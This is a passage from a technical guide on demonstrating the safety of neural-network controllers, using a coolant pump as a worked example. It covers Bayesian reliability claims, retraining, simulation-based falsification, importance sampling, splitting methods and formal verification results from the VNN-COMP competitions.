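All of these calculations treat one demand, or one mile, as much like another. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects that a mile on an empty motorway and a mile in city traffic carry different risks. He divides driving into operating conditions and writes the overall accident rate as a weighted sum:

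Θ = ψ₁Θ₁ + ψ₂Θ₂ + … + ψₙΘₙ

Here Θᵢ is the accident rate in condition i, and ψᵢ is the share of driving done in that condition. The sum has the same form as Σ wᵢqᵢ for the pump's four kinds of demand, but Popov treats both the rates and the weights as uncertain and updates both from the test.

In his example, five cars drive a total of 500 miles without an accident. Each rate Θᵢ starts with a beta distribution, whose mean is α/(α + β). After Nᵢ miles without an accident, the mean falls to α/(α + β + Nᵢ). The weights start with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over shares that add up to one. Its parameters act like miles already observed, and here they total only 100.

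| Condition | Rate before | Weight before | Test miles | Rate after | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0066 | 10% | 127 | 0.0047 | 22.8% |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 10% | 123 | 0.0022 | 22.2% |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 40% | 109 | 0.0012 | 24.8% |
| 4 | 0.0020 | 30% | 76 | 0.0019 | 17.7% |
| 5 | 0.0025 | 10% | 65 | 0.0021 | 12.5% |

The expected accident rate falls in every condition, but the weighted total rises from 0.00229 to 0.00245 accidents per mile. This happens because the cars spent about a quarter of the test in the most dangerous condition, so the model predicts more driving there. A calculation that used only the total of 500 accident-free miles, without the conditions, would have predicted a lower accident rate.

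The result depends on treating the test miles as a sample of future use. If the weights stay at their original values, the expected rate falls to 0.00195, so the whole increase comes from the change in weights. That change is justified if customers chose the routes, because their trips are evidence of how customers will drive. But if test engineers deliberately sent the cars into difficult traffic, the mix of miles is weak evidence of later use, and the original weights should stay.

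Popov's objection is more serious when a test is too easy. If the pump's network handled 2,995 simulated demands without failure, but all of them were fast losses of flow, the formula would support a SIL 3 claim even though the network misses 60% of slow losses. Weighting each kind of demand by its share in service would reveal the problem, because the test would not have reduced the uncertainty about the failure rate for slow losses.

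After the 500 accident-free miles, CBI gives 2.83% confidence that the accident rate is at most one in 1,000 miles, whereas Popov's model gives 2.3%. He concludes that CBI isn't always conservative. It gives the worst result among all prior distributions that fit the assessor's beliefs, but only on the assumption that conditions don't change, which his model drops. After two accidents in 500 miles, the confidence under CBI falls to about one in a million, while his model still gives 2.2%. Popov calls his examples contrived and acknowledges that his own assumption, that the rates in different conditions are independent, needs justification. The rates may be related, since a fault that shows up in rain may also show up in fog.

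Researchers who use CBI acknowledge part of this limitation. Bishop and colleagues require past demands to have the same distribution as future ones, and warn against predicting winter safety from summer driving. Salako and Muhammad restrict their data to a single "slice" of operation, such as one version of the software on dry city streets by day within a narrow range of speeds. A constant failure probability is more plausible within a slice, which partly answers Popov's objection, but evidence from one slice then no longer counts for the others. To support the limit of 10⁻³ separately for each of the pump's four kinds of demand, a plant would need four failure-free runs of 2,995 demands each.

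### Widening the use in stages

Bishop and colleagues avoid the impossible sample sizes by estimating the probability that the system will have no mishap during a limited period ahead, rather than a failure rate for its whole life. If that probability is high enough, the operator runs the system for that period, and each mishap-free period supports a longer one.

The assessor states only a prior probability P₀ that the system has no dangerous faults at all. Suppose the operator wants to run the system for k times as long as it has already run. Let u be the probability that a faulty system would have survived the operation so far. The probability of a mishap in the coming period is then

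(1 − P₀)(u − u^(k+1)) / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)u]

The assessor doesn't know u, so the method uses the value that gives the highest probability of a mishap. A very bad system would probably have failed already, and a nearly perfect one probably won't fail soon, so the worst case is in between. With P₀ = 0.9 and k = 5, the worst case is u ≈ 0.7, which gives a 6% chance of a mishap. Raising P₀ to 0.92 reduces this to 5%.

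With that prior, a fixed number of machines that have run for one year without a mishap can run for five more at 95% confidence. If the manufacturer adds machines at a steady rate, the same amount of future operation takes less calendar time, and the period shrinks to

√(k + 1) − 1 = 1.45

years for each year so far. After five years of steady production, the manufacturer could look 7.2 years ahead. Doubling the production rate at that point would cut this to 5.8 years. A manufacturer can therefore control the risk by choosing how fast the fleet grows.

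The total chance of a mishap over any number of stages is at most 1 − P₀, or 8% in this example, because a system without dangerous faults never has one. The risks of successive stages therefore don't simply add up. But claims about long periods still require high prior confidence. To be 95% confident of avoiding a mishap over a period a hundred times as long as the record, the assessor must start with a P₀ of about 0.95.

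This approach suits simple systems in controlled places, such as an autonomous crane in a factory. Bishop and colleagues don't think a substantial probability of zero faults is plausible for the complex learned functions of ordinary cars. For those, an assessor could instead state a prior confidence in a very low failure rate, which has nearly the same effect over a short enough period. Any mishap in this early phase destroys that confidence completely. They think this is reasonable, because a system expected to average one serious accident per 100 million kilometres shouldn't have one in the first 100,000.

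### What a retrained network inherits

All the calculations assume that the network stays the same. After retraining, the old network's operating record supports a failure-rate claim for the new one only to the extent that engineers can argue the new one is no worse.

Zhao and colleagues extend CBI to this case. The assessor adds a confidence φ that the new version's failure probability is no higher than the old one's, and the method again finds the worst prior distribution that fits. Suppose the pump's old network had 830 demands without a miss, enough for 95% confidence in the limit of 10⁻³. The retrained network then needs this many clean demands of its own for the same claim:

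| Confidence that the new network is no worse | Further demands for the network | Further miles for a car after 69 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 242 | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 2,190 | about 170 million |

At 80%, the retrained network needs more demands than the old one did, because the assessor was 90% confident that the old network met its target of one miss in 10,000 but has only this weaker comparison for the new one. If separate evidence justified the same 90% for the new network, engineers could ignore the old record and start again with 830 demands. For any φ below 100%, a very long clean record for the old version eventually makes the requirement stricter, because it shows that the old version was extremely good, which leaves more room for the new one to be worse.

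A history of successful updates is weak support for φ. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models, which extrapolate a trend in failures, to 51 months of Waymo reports covering 528 disengagements, in which a human driver took over. The better models predicted a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles until the next disengagement. But if the latest update had made the cars much worse, the models' predictions would not reflect the change until another failure occurred. The same applies to a network that has improved with each of its last ten retrainings.

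The recorded demands may be the most useful evidence to carry over to a retrained network, provided engineers kept them out of the retraining. If the plant saved the readings from all 830, replaying them gives 830 new trials in minutes. This works because the readings before the start command don't depend on which network was running. The evidence weakens if engineers reject several retrained networks and keep the first that passes, since each attempt gives a bad network another chance to pass by luck. Replay is much less informative for continuous control. The cooling-tower controller's actions affect every later temperature, so the old recordings don't show the states that a new controller would produce. Engineers have to run the new controller with a real or simulated plant.

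## How does simulation find failures that random testing misses?

A simulator that draws demands at random from the operating profile needs as many as any other random test, about three divided by the target failure probability. It can run more demands in a night than the pump will receive in ten thousand years, but it can't always run enough, because a detailed plant model may take minutes per run.

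Engineers can instead choose the simulated conditions deliberately, and the right choice depends on their aim. A developer who wants to improve the network needs examples of failures, while an assessor judging its safety integrity level (SIL) needs the probability of failure. Examples alone don't give that probability, because a search may find a failure within 30 runs even though the conditions for it arise once in a million years.

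### Turning a requirement into a score

Falsification is a search for conditions under which a simulated system breaks a written requirement. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate it with a model of a car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. They turn the requirement into a score, called robustness:

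ρ = 120 − (highest speed in the first 20 seconds)

Full throttle for the first part of the run and none afterwards gives a score of +0.42. Full throttle throughout gives −0.21, which is a violation because the score is negative. A pass/fail test would count the first run as an ordinary pass, but its score shows that it was a near miss and that similar inputs are worth trying.

Fixed rules combine margins into a score for longer requirements. "Always" takes the smallest margin during the run, "eventually" takes the largest, and "A and B" takes the smaller of the margins for A and B. The last rule can mislead a search when the margins have different units. Suppose the pump must keep the coolant below 60°C and reach full flow, with margins of 4°C and 200 litres per minute. The score is then 4, and changing the flow doesn't affect it until the flow margin drops below 4. Engineers should therefore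 scale the margins before combining them.

The search varies the inputs to minimize the score. For the car, the inputs are seven throttle settings and three brake settings, which the program joins into smooth curves. The score has kinks and many local low points, so most tools use methods that don't need its slope. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) divides these methods into passive ones, which spread their inputs across the space, and active ones, which learn how the score depends on the inputs and use that to pick the next test. FReaK, an active tool, fits a linear model to the simulations so far, calculates which input should give the lowest score, and simulates it next.

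### Searches on trained networks

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compare such tools on several systems, two of which have trained controllers. In one, a network holds a magnet at a set height above an electromagnet. In the other, a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, controls a steam condenser. FReaK and random sampling each had ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The third method in the table, which uses a large language model to propose inputs, had only 100 simulations per attempt. The table gives the number of successful attempts and the mean number of simulations they took.

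| Requirement | Random sampling | FReaK | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet, NN | 10 of 10 (38.6) | 10 of 10 (2.0) | 1 of 10 (97) |
| Magnet, NNβ | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (30.9) | 0 of 10 |
| Magnet, NNx | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (192.3) | 10 of 10 (1.0) |
| Steam condenser | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (45.1) | 0 of 10 |

On the first requirement, FReaK was about 19 times as fast as random sampling. On the other three, random sampling found no failures in 15,000 simulations, so only a lower limit on the speed-up can be calculated. With 95% confidence, random sampling would need more than 5,000 simulations on average to find a failure, which makes FReaK at least 160 times as fast on NNβ, 26 times on NNx and 110 times on the condenser.

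The language model uses the signal names, the text of the requirement and the results of earlier runs. It found a violation of NNx with its first simulation in every attempt, which a purely numerical method could do only by luck, but it never found a violation of the condenser's requirement. Engineers should probably run more than one method, because a method can be excellent on one requirement and useless on another for the same network.

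### The most probable path to a failure

A search for the lowest score may return a failure that nobody needs to worry about. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into our lane at the last moment, and no controller could then avoid a collision. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure instead. If x_t is the disturbance at step t and s_t the state of the simulation, the aim is to

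maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … , provided that the run ends in a failure

A second program uses reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability density, so maximising the sum of these rewards also maximises the product of the densities. At the end of the run, it receives a large bonus if the system failed, or a penalty equal to the remaining distance to a failure if it did not.

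Suppose the pump's network fails after a single sensor error of six standard deviations, and also after four successive errors of two standard deviations each. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the log-likelihoods (leaving out a constant) are −6²/2 = −18 for the single error and 4 × (−2²/2) = −8 for the four smaller ones. The four smaller errors are e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely, so the failure they cause is the one to fix first.

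Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs for each, and found a near collision in 18. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. The starting positions already made a conflict likely, and the search chose pilot movements that made a near collision more likely, so the 18% doesn't estimate how often near collisions happen in real flight.

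Encounters between three aircraft produced near collisions in 25 of 100 searches. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and instructions to hold the same climb rate, so they approached one another without gaining vertical separation. One such case had a probability density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻¹⁶ for another three-aircraft failure. The developers already knew of the problem, which is some evidence that the search finds failures that matter. ACAS X isn't a trained network, but the method could test one in the same way because it needs no knowledge of the controller's internals.

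Later work improved the search. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) used deep reinforcement learning to find likelier failures than Lee and colleagues' tree search, with less computation. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), Moss, Lee and colleagues found more failures, and likelier ones, than they did with baseline methods.

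A variant of the method, useful after retraining, runs two controllers side by side and rewards disturbances that make one fail but not the other. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters and found 28 near collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with its predecessor, TCAS. The reverse search found 39 that occurred with TCAS but not with ACAS X. For the pump, the same method could search for demands that the old network handled and the new one does not.

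### Weighting each failure by its probability

To estimate a probability from deliberately chosen conditions, engineers have to correct for the choice. Let p(x) be the operating profile, D the set of conditions on which the network fails, and g(x) the distribution from which the test draws its conditions. Multiplying and dividing by g changes nothing:

PFD = ∫_D p(x) dx = ∫_D [p(x)/g(x)] g(x) dx

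The last integral is an average over conditions drawn from g. After n runs, the estimate is therefore

PFD ≈ (1/n) × (sum of p(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ) over the runs that failed)

Importance sampling estimates the probability of failure in use by weighting each failure in the test by its probability in use divided by its probability in the test. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, state that for the estimate to be right on average, every failure that can occur in use must have a probability above zero in the test.

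Suppose engineers have retrained the pump's network, and it now misses a demand only when the flow meter is badly wrong. The meter's error in operation, x, is normally distributed and measured in standard deviations. The network fails when x is above 3.8, because the high reading hides the loss of flow. It also fails when x is below −3.8, because it has learned to ignore readings so low that the meter seems broken. Each case has a probability of 0.000072, so the true PFD is 0.000145, which is in the SIL 3 band.

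Plain sampling has an 87% chance of finding no failure in 1,000 runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that estimating a probability near 10⁻ʳ within 10% takes 10ʳ⁺² runs, which is about 690,000 here.

Now suppose the engineers know only about the high readings, and draw x from a normal distribution centred on 3.8. Half the runs fail, and each failure has weight e^(7.22 − 3.8x), which is 0.00034 at x = 4. After 1,000 runs the estimate is about 0.000072, with a standard error of 6.5%. This is half the true value, despite the small standard error, and would move the network from SIL 3 to SIL 4.

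The formula is still correct on average, because the test distribution is above zero everywhere. But that distribution would produce an x below −3.8 only about once in 70 trillion runs. The standard error does not reveal this problem, because engineers calculate it from the same runs, none of which reached the second failure region. If they centred half the runs on 3.8 and the other half on −3.8, they would estimate a failure probability of about 0.000145, again with a standard error of 6.5%. Plain sampling would need 1.6 million runs for the same precision.

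### Confident underestimates in practice

Delecki and colleagues observed this error in a simulated pendulum that could fall left or right under a rule-based controller. The true probability of a fall was about 0.00002, and they ran ten trials of each method, with 50,000 runs per trial. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits the test distribution to the worst runs so far, pushed the pendulum in only one direction. Its estimates were 54% too low on average, with a spread of only 5 percentage points. Plain sampling's estimates were 39% too low on average, but their spread of 99 points made the uncertainty obvious. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) also warns that estimates become less stable when there are several separate failure regions.

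Delecki and colleagues propose a method that uses a neural network to choose each disturbance based on the pendulum's current state, so it can push left when the pendulum leans left and right when it leans right. The method's estimates were only 4% too low on average, with a spread of 6 points.

Long simulations make the weights harder to control, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. If each ratio is 0.95, a 200-step run has a weight of 0.000035, and if each is 1.05, the weight is about 17,000. A few runs can then dominate the estimate.

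One way to limit the weights is to draw some of the runs from the operating profile. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) do this in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* and show that no weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), where α is the share of runs from the other distribution. If α is 0.5, no weight can exceed 2.

Even with this, 1,000 runs aren't enough for the pump. The 500 or so ordinary runs have a 3.6% chance of reaching the failures the engineers don't know about. If one of them does, it adds 0.002 to the estimate, about 14 times the true total. But the cap lets Dietrich and colleagues derive an upper confidence bound that accounts for this possibility. After 1,000 runs, the 95% bound for the pump would be at least 0.017, which supports no more than SIL 1.

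The benefit also depends on how rare the failures are. In a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), the region that Dietrich and colleagues learned left out some failures. After a million runs, their upper bound on the failure probability was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain sampling and a true value of about 0.0137. The gain was small because plain sampling would already produce thousands of failures in a million runs.

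*Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) objects that someone has to certify how well a learned test distribution covers the failures. It proposes keeping the operating profile as the test distribution and using a trained classifier only to subtract a correction whose average is zero. A poor classifier then makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

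### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Splitting methods divide a rare failure into a chain of more likely events. *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation* (2026) lists several methods that use intermediate levels in this way, including subset simulation. For the pump, let the score be 3.8 minus the size of the meter's error, so that it turns negative when the network fails. The calculation could go like this:

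1. Run 1,000 demands from the operating profile and keep the 100 with the lowest scores. Their errors are larger than about 1.64 standard deviations.
2. Make small random changes to these 100 until there are 1,000 again, rejecting any change that raises the score above the level reached. The procedure has to preserve the relative probabilities of the operating profile. Keep the lowest 100, whose errors exceed about 2.58.
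3. Do the same once more, which brings the errors above about 3.29.
4. Generate 1,000 demands beyond that level and count the failures. About 145 of them fail.

The estimate is the product of the four shares:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.145 = 0.000145

If these 4,000 runs were independent, their standard error would be about 18%, compared with about 130% for 4,000 plain runs. The real error is somewhat larger because demands that descend from the same survivor resemble each other.

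The method doesn't require knowing in advance where the failures are, because the first 1,000 runs include errors in both directions and about 50 survivors come from each. But it relies on the score falling gradually as a failure approaches. If the network's score stayed flat for low readings until an abrupt failure at −3.8, all the survivors would come from the high readings, and the estimate would again be half the true value.

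### When a search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues found no near collision in 82 of their 100 two-aircraft encounters, and they write that it is uncertain whether none was possible or the search had missed it. The language model clearly missed failures in the condenser, finding none in 1,000 simulations, although FReaK needed only 45 on average to find one. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) accordingly classes falsification among the methods with weaker guarantees than formal verification, which can cover all starting states.

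If random sampling finds no failures, it still supports an upper limit on the probability of failure. For the condenser, this limit holds only for uniformly distributed inputs, not for those met in use. A directed search doesn't support such a limit, because each run depends on the ones before it. If an importance-sampling test finds no failures, engineers can safely count only the runs drawn from the operating profile. When these make up half the total, a SIL 3 claim takes about 5,990 runs instead of 2,995.

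Engineers can test how well a search works by planting failures. They alter a copy of the network so that it misses demands in a small, known region, and check whether the search finds that region. A search that finds 19 of 20 planted regions deserves more trust than one that finds five. Planted regions may be easier to find than those that training produces, so the result is only a check on the search and doesn't measure the original network's reliability.

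### Errors in the simulator

A simulator can produce failures that wouldn't happen in reality and miss others that would. The ACAS X simulator probably did both. It left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots of nearby aircraft before the system tells them to manoeuvre, so Lee and colleagues consider sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft even rarer than their model predicts. It also modelled sensors as noise-free and pilots as always obeying after a fixed delay, which could hide failures caused by noise or a slow response.

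If one constant is wrong, starting conditions judged safe can lead to collisions. Dietrich and colleagues took a set of starting conditions that was safe for a car following another, assuming it could brake at 8 m/s². When they simulated braking at 3 m/s² instead, about 0.8% of the starts in that set ended in a collision. At 20 m/s, the weaker braking increases the stopping distance from 25 to 67 metres.

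If engineers know the largest error the simulator can make, they can allow for it in the score. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025), a method for testing hand-written control programs, adds an error term to each step of the plant model and assumes that the term's maximum size is known. For the pump, suppose the simulated temperature is never wrong by more than 2°C during a demand. A score above 2 then means that the real plant would also stay within its limit, and a score below −2 means that it would not. A score between −2 and 2 doesn't show whether the real plant would stay within its limit.

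However, the error can build up. If each step adds at most 0.1°C of error and the plant amplifies existing errors by 2% per step, the total could reach 11°C after 60 steps. Tsujio and colleagues assume their limit, but plant operators would have to establish it by measurement.

The searches on ACAS X, the pendulum and the trained networks all ran in simulation, so they don't show how many of the failures would also occur on physical equipment. Engineers can check by repeating some of the simulated demands on a test rig. The failures are few enough to repeat with little testing, and any that recur on the rig need fixing, however accurate the simulator is.

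The simulated passes are a much larger problem, because

real PFD = P(fails in simulation) × P(then fails in reality) + P(passes in simulation) × P(then fails in reality)

Suppose the simulator gives the pump's network a PFD of 0.000145, and engineers repeat 300 of the simulated passes on the rig without a failure. They can then be 95% confident that at most 1% of the simulated passes would fail in reality, so the real PFD could be as high as about 0.01, seventy times the simulated figure. To support a SIL 3 claim from rig tests alone, they would need to repeat about 3,000 passes, the same number of tests they would need without a simulator. If they repeat fewer, the claim has to rest on knowledge of the physics, such as measured heat transfer and pump start-up times across the full range of conditions that the search covered.

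## What can be proved about the network alone?

A test covers only the inputs that engineers actually run. Formal verification covers every input in a chosen set, because it reasons about the network's weights instead of trying examples. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the problem as

F(x) > 0 for all x in B

Here B is a box, meaning that each input has a lower and an upper limit, and the function F is positive when the output is safe. The pump starts when the network's score exceeds 3, so F could be the score minus 3. B could contain all readings with a temperature of 60 to 90°C and a flow below half its normal value. A program called a verifier then tries to prove the statement or find a counterexample, an input in B that makes the statement false.

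A proof doesn't depend on the operating profile. If it covers a whole cell, the miss rate for that cell is zero in the cell-by-cell sum for the probability of failure on demand (PFD), however often demands fall there. The proof therefore still holds if the network moves to a plant with older pipework. After retraining, engineers can run the verifier again.

### Two cases for every unit

Most verifiers work best on networks built from ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input. A unit is off when its input is negative and on when its input is positive. For any fixed combination of on and off units, the network is a single linear formula, which is easy to check over a box of inputs. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

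Most of these combinations can't occur, and many units stay on or off throughout the box. Only the unstable units, which can switch within the box, add cases. The difficulty therefore depends on the number of unstable units as well as the network's size. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable units, which makes the same requirement harder to prove.

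The exponential growth is probably unavoidable in the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that encode logic formulas as ReLU networks. Each network can produce a certain output only if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes its formula true. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve every such formula quickly, and no known method does that.

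### One small network, several methods

Suppose a controller limits its command to 1 with two ReLU units:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

When x is between 0 and 1, the second unit is off and y equals x. When x is above 1, both units are on and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. Over the box from 0 to 2, y therefore lies between 0 and 1. The task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.

Interval arithmetic passes only the lowest and highest values through each step. ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1], so the computed range for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]. This range is correct but too wide, because the calculation does not use the fact that both units receive the same x. A difference of 2 would require x to be 2 in the first unit and at most 1 in the second.

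Linear bound propagation keeps x in the formulas. The first unit is never off in this box, so ReLU(x) is simply x. The second is unstable, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines:

α(x − 1) ≤ ReLU(x − 1) ≤ x/2, for any slope α from 0 to 1

Subtracting these from x gives

x/2 ≤ y ≤ (1 − α)x + α

The lower bound is never below 0. The upper bound reaches 2 if α is 0, but it is 1 everywhere if α is 1, which proves the requirement. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts such slopes automatically to tighten the bounds. In a larger network, it carries the lines from layer to layer until it has one linear bound on F. To find that bound's minimum over the box, it sets each input to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if it is negative. But every unstable unit can add some slack, and in a deep network there may be no choice of slopes that removes all of it.

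Branch and bound then divides the problem. If α had stayed at 0 in the example, the verifier could split the box at x = 1. In the left half, the second unit is off and y = x, which is at most 1. In the right half, the unit is on and the two x terms cancel, leaving y = 1. Splitting is much less effective with plain intervals. On the right half, they still give y a range of [0, 2], and cutting that half into pieces of width w narrows this only to [1 − w, 1 + w]. Proving that y stays below 1.01 would take more than 100 pieces, and no number of pieces would prove that y never exceeds 1.

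| Method | Range found for y |
|---|---|
| Intervals | [−1, 2] |
| Intervals, split at x = 1 | [0, 2] |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | [0, 2] |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | [0, 1] |
| Linear bounds, split at x = 1 | [0, 1] |

For real networks, the splitting continues until the verifier has proved every part or found a counterexample. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once, according to Li and colleagues. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits the input ranges of small networks and the on/off cases of large ones.

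Solver-based methods turn the question into a set of constraints and search for a violation. Let r be the output of the second unit and δ a switch that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. Over this box, four constraints describe the unit exactly:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ x − 1, r ≤ δ, r ≤ x − δ

A violation would need x − r > 1. If δ = 0, the constraints force r to be 0 and x to be at most 1, so x − r is at most 1. If δ = 1, they force r to equal x − 1, so x − r is exactly 1. Neither case allows a violation, so the proof is complete. Li and colleagues write that general-purpose solvers typically scale poorly, partly because they make little use of graphics processors. Several verifiers combine the approaches, and α,β-CROWN uses a solver with switches like δ for smaller networks.

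A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved something false, and complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. Interval arithmetic without splitting is sound but incomplete, because the interval [−1, 2] neither proves that y stays at or below 1 nor supplies a counterexample. Linear bounds with splitting are complete for ReLU networks, at least with exact arithmetic, since the verifier can eventually consider every on/off case. SobolBox, which samples the network and searches near the highest and lowest outputs, is neither sound nor complete. It can report that a requirement holds when its search has missed a violation, and its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound".

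### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

The best-known test problems come from ACAS Xu, a turn-advising variant of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. It uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and movements of the two aircraft and scores five possible advisories. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties of these networks in 2017, together with an early solver called Reluplex. One property is that the networks must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Researchers now check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. In the original tests, solving a problem took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

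In 2026, three verifiers each solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Most took less than five seconds, and one of the hardest took between 13 and 18. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware, since all three verifiers ran on a graphics processor, but the methods have also changed a great deal.

The answers were 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. A counterexample is a set of inputs for which one network violates a specified property, which doesn't mean that two aircraft would collide. An engineer then has to decide whether the network or the property is at fault.

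### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

The ACAS Xu results come from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. The organisers run every verifier on cloud computers of equal cost. Under the scoring rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. On each benchmark, a group of related problems, the best verifier scores 100 and the others receive a proportion of that.

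The 2025 edition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. α,β-CROWN won, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. NNV and nnenum would have swapped places under an alternative scoring scheme that the organisers considered.

Thirteen verifiers competed in 2026, on 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems (94%). Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and had no penalised answers. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that shows what a non-expert could achieve, solved 1,551. The gap between SuperSimple and the leaders matters to a plant without verification specialists, because the leading teams may tune their settings for each benchmark.

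### Which networks are within reach

The table gives the results of the best-scoring verifier in 2026 for several kinds of network. For vision transformers, it gives the results of the runner-up, α,β-CROWN, because the top result on that benchmark is doubtful.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
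| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for the largest network, partly because some of them changed only a single pixel. But it left 77 of 200 problems unsolved for transformers about two thousand times smaller, which contain more complicated operations than ReLU. The percentages also don't describe ordinary requirements, because the proposers of the photograph and transformer benchmarks had removed problems that a simple method could solve.

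The pump's network, with 5,000 weights and 20 inputs, is smaller than an ACAS Xu network but has four times as many inputs. Verifiers could probably check it within minutes, although nobody can be sure before trying.

For camera networks, the answer is often unfavourable even when the verifier finishes. One 2026 benchmark uses six image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. The network that did best on small disturbances classified 83.5% of its test photographs correctly, but α,β-CROWN could also prove for only 66.0% that the label stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its range. For a similar network with a limit of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each problem and left 5% unsolved across the six networks. These results are far from what a safety function needs.

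### Wrong answers and doubtful proofs

Ladner and colleagues list 1,135 incorrect results or missing counterexamples on the regular benchmarks. Agate, an early prototype, produced 955 of them, which its developer blames on a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10 and SobolBox 2, while CORA and the winner had one each. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT solved 963 problems correctly but had 86 penalties and ended with −3,270 points, which counted as zero.

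A false proof is far more dangerous than a false counterexample because it can hide a hazard, whereas engineers can expose a false counterexample by running the network on the input. ACT's three errors on ACAS Xu concerned properties that do hold, so they would have wasted time but not hidden a hazard. The error total doesn't separate the two types, and it probably misses some false proofs, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and normally discover a false proof only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample.

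On the transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems and scored 100, while the overall winner proved 123. Nothing in the results confirms or refutes the additional proofs. ACT may have a better method for transformers, or some of its proofs may be wrong. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all problems with counterexamples that a search could find, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers.

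SoundnessBench addresses this problem by planting counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find. NeuralSAT received 8 penalties on the benchmark's 60 problems, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty of the regular track there. A plant that relies on a proof should at least repeat it with a second verifier that uses different code. It would be better for the verifier to write out its proof in steps that a small, separate program can check. The competition's organisers want to require this eventually.

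### From the proof to the chip

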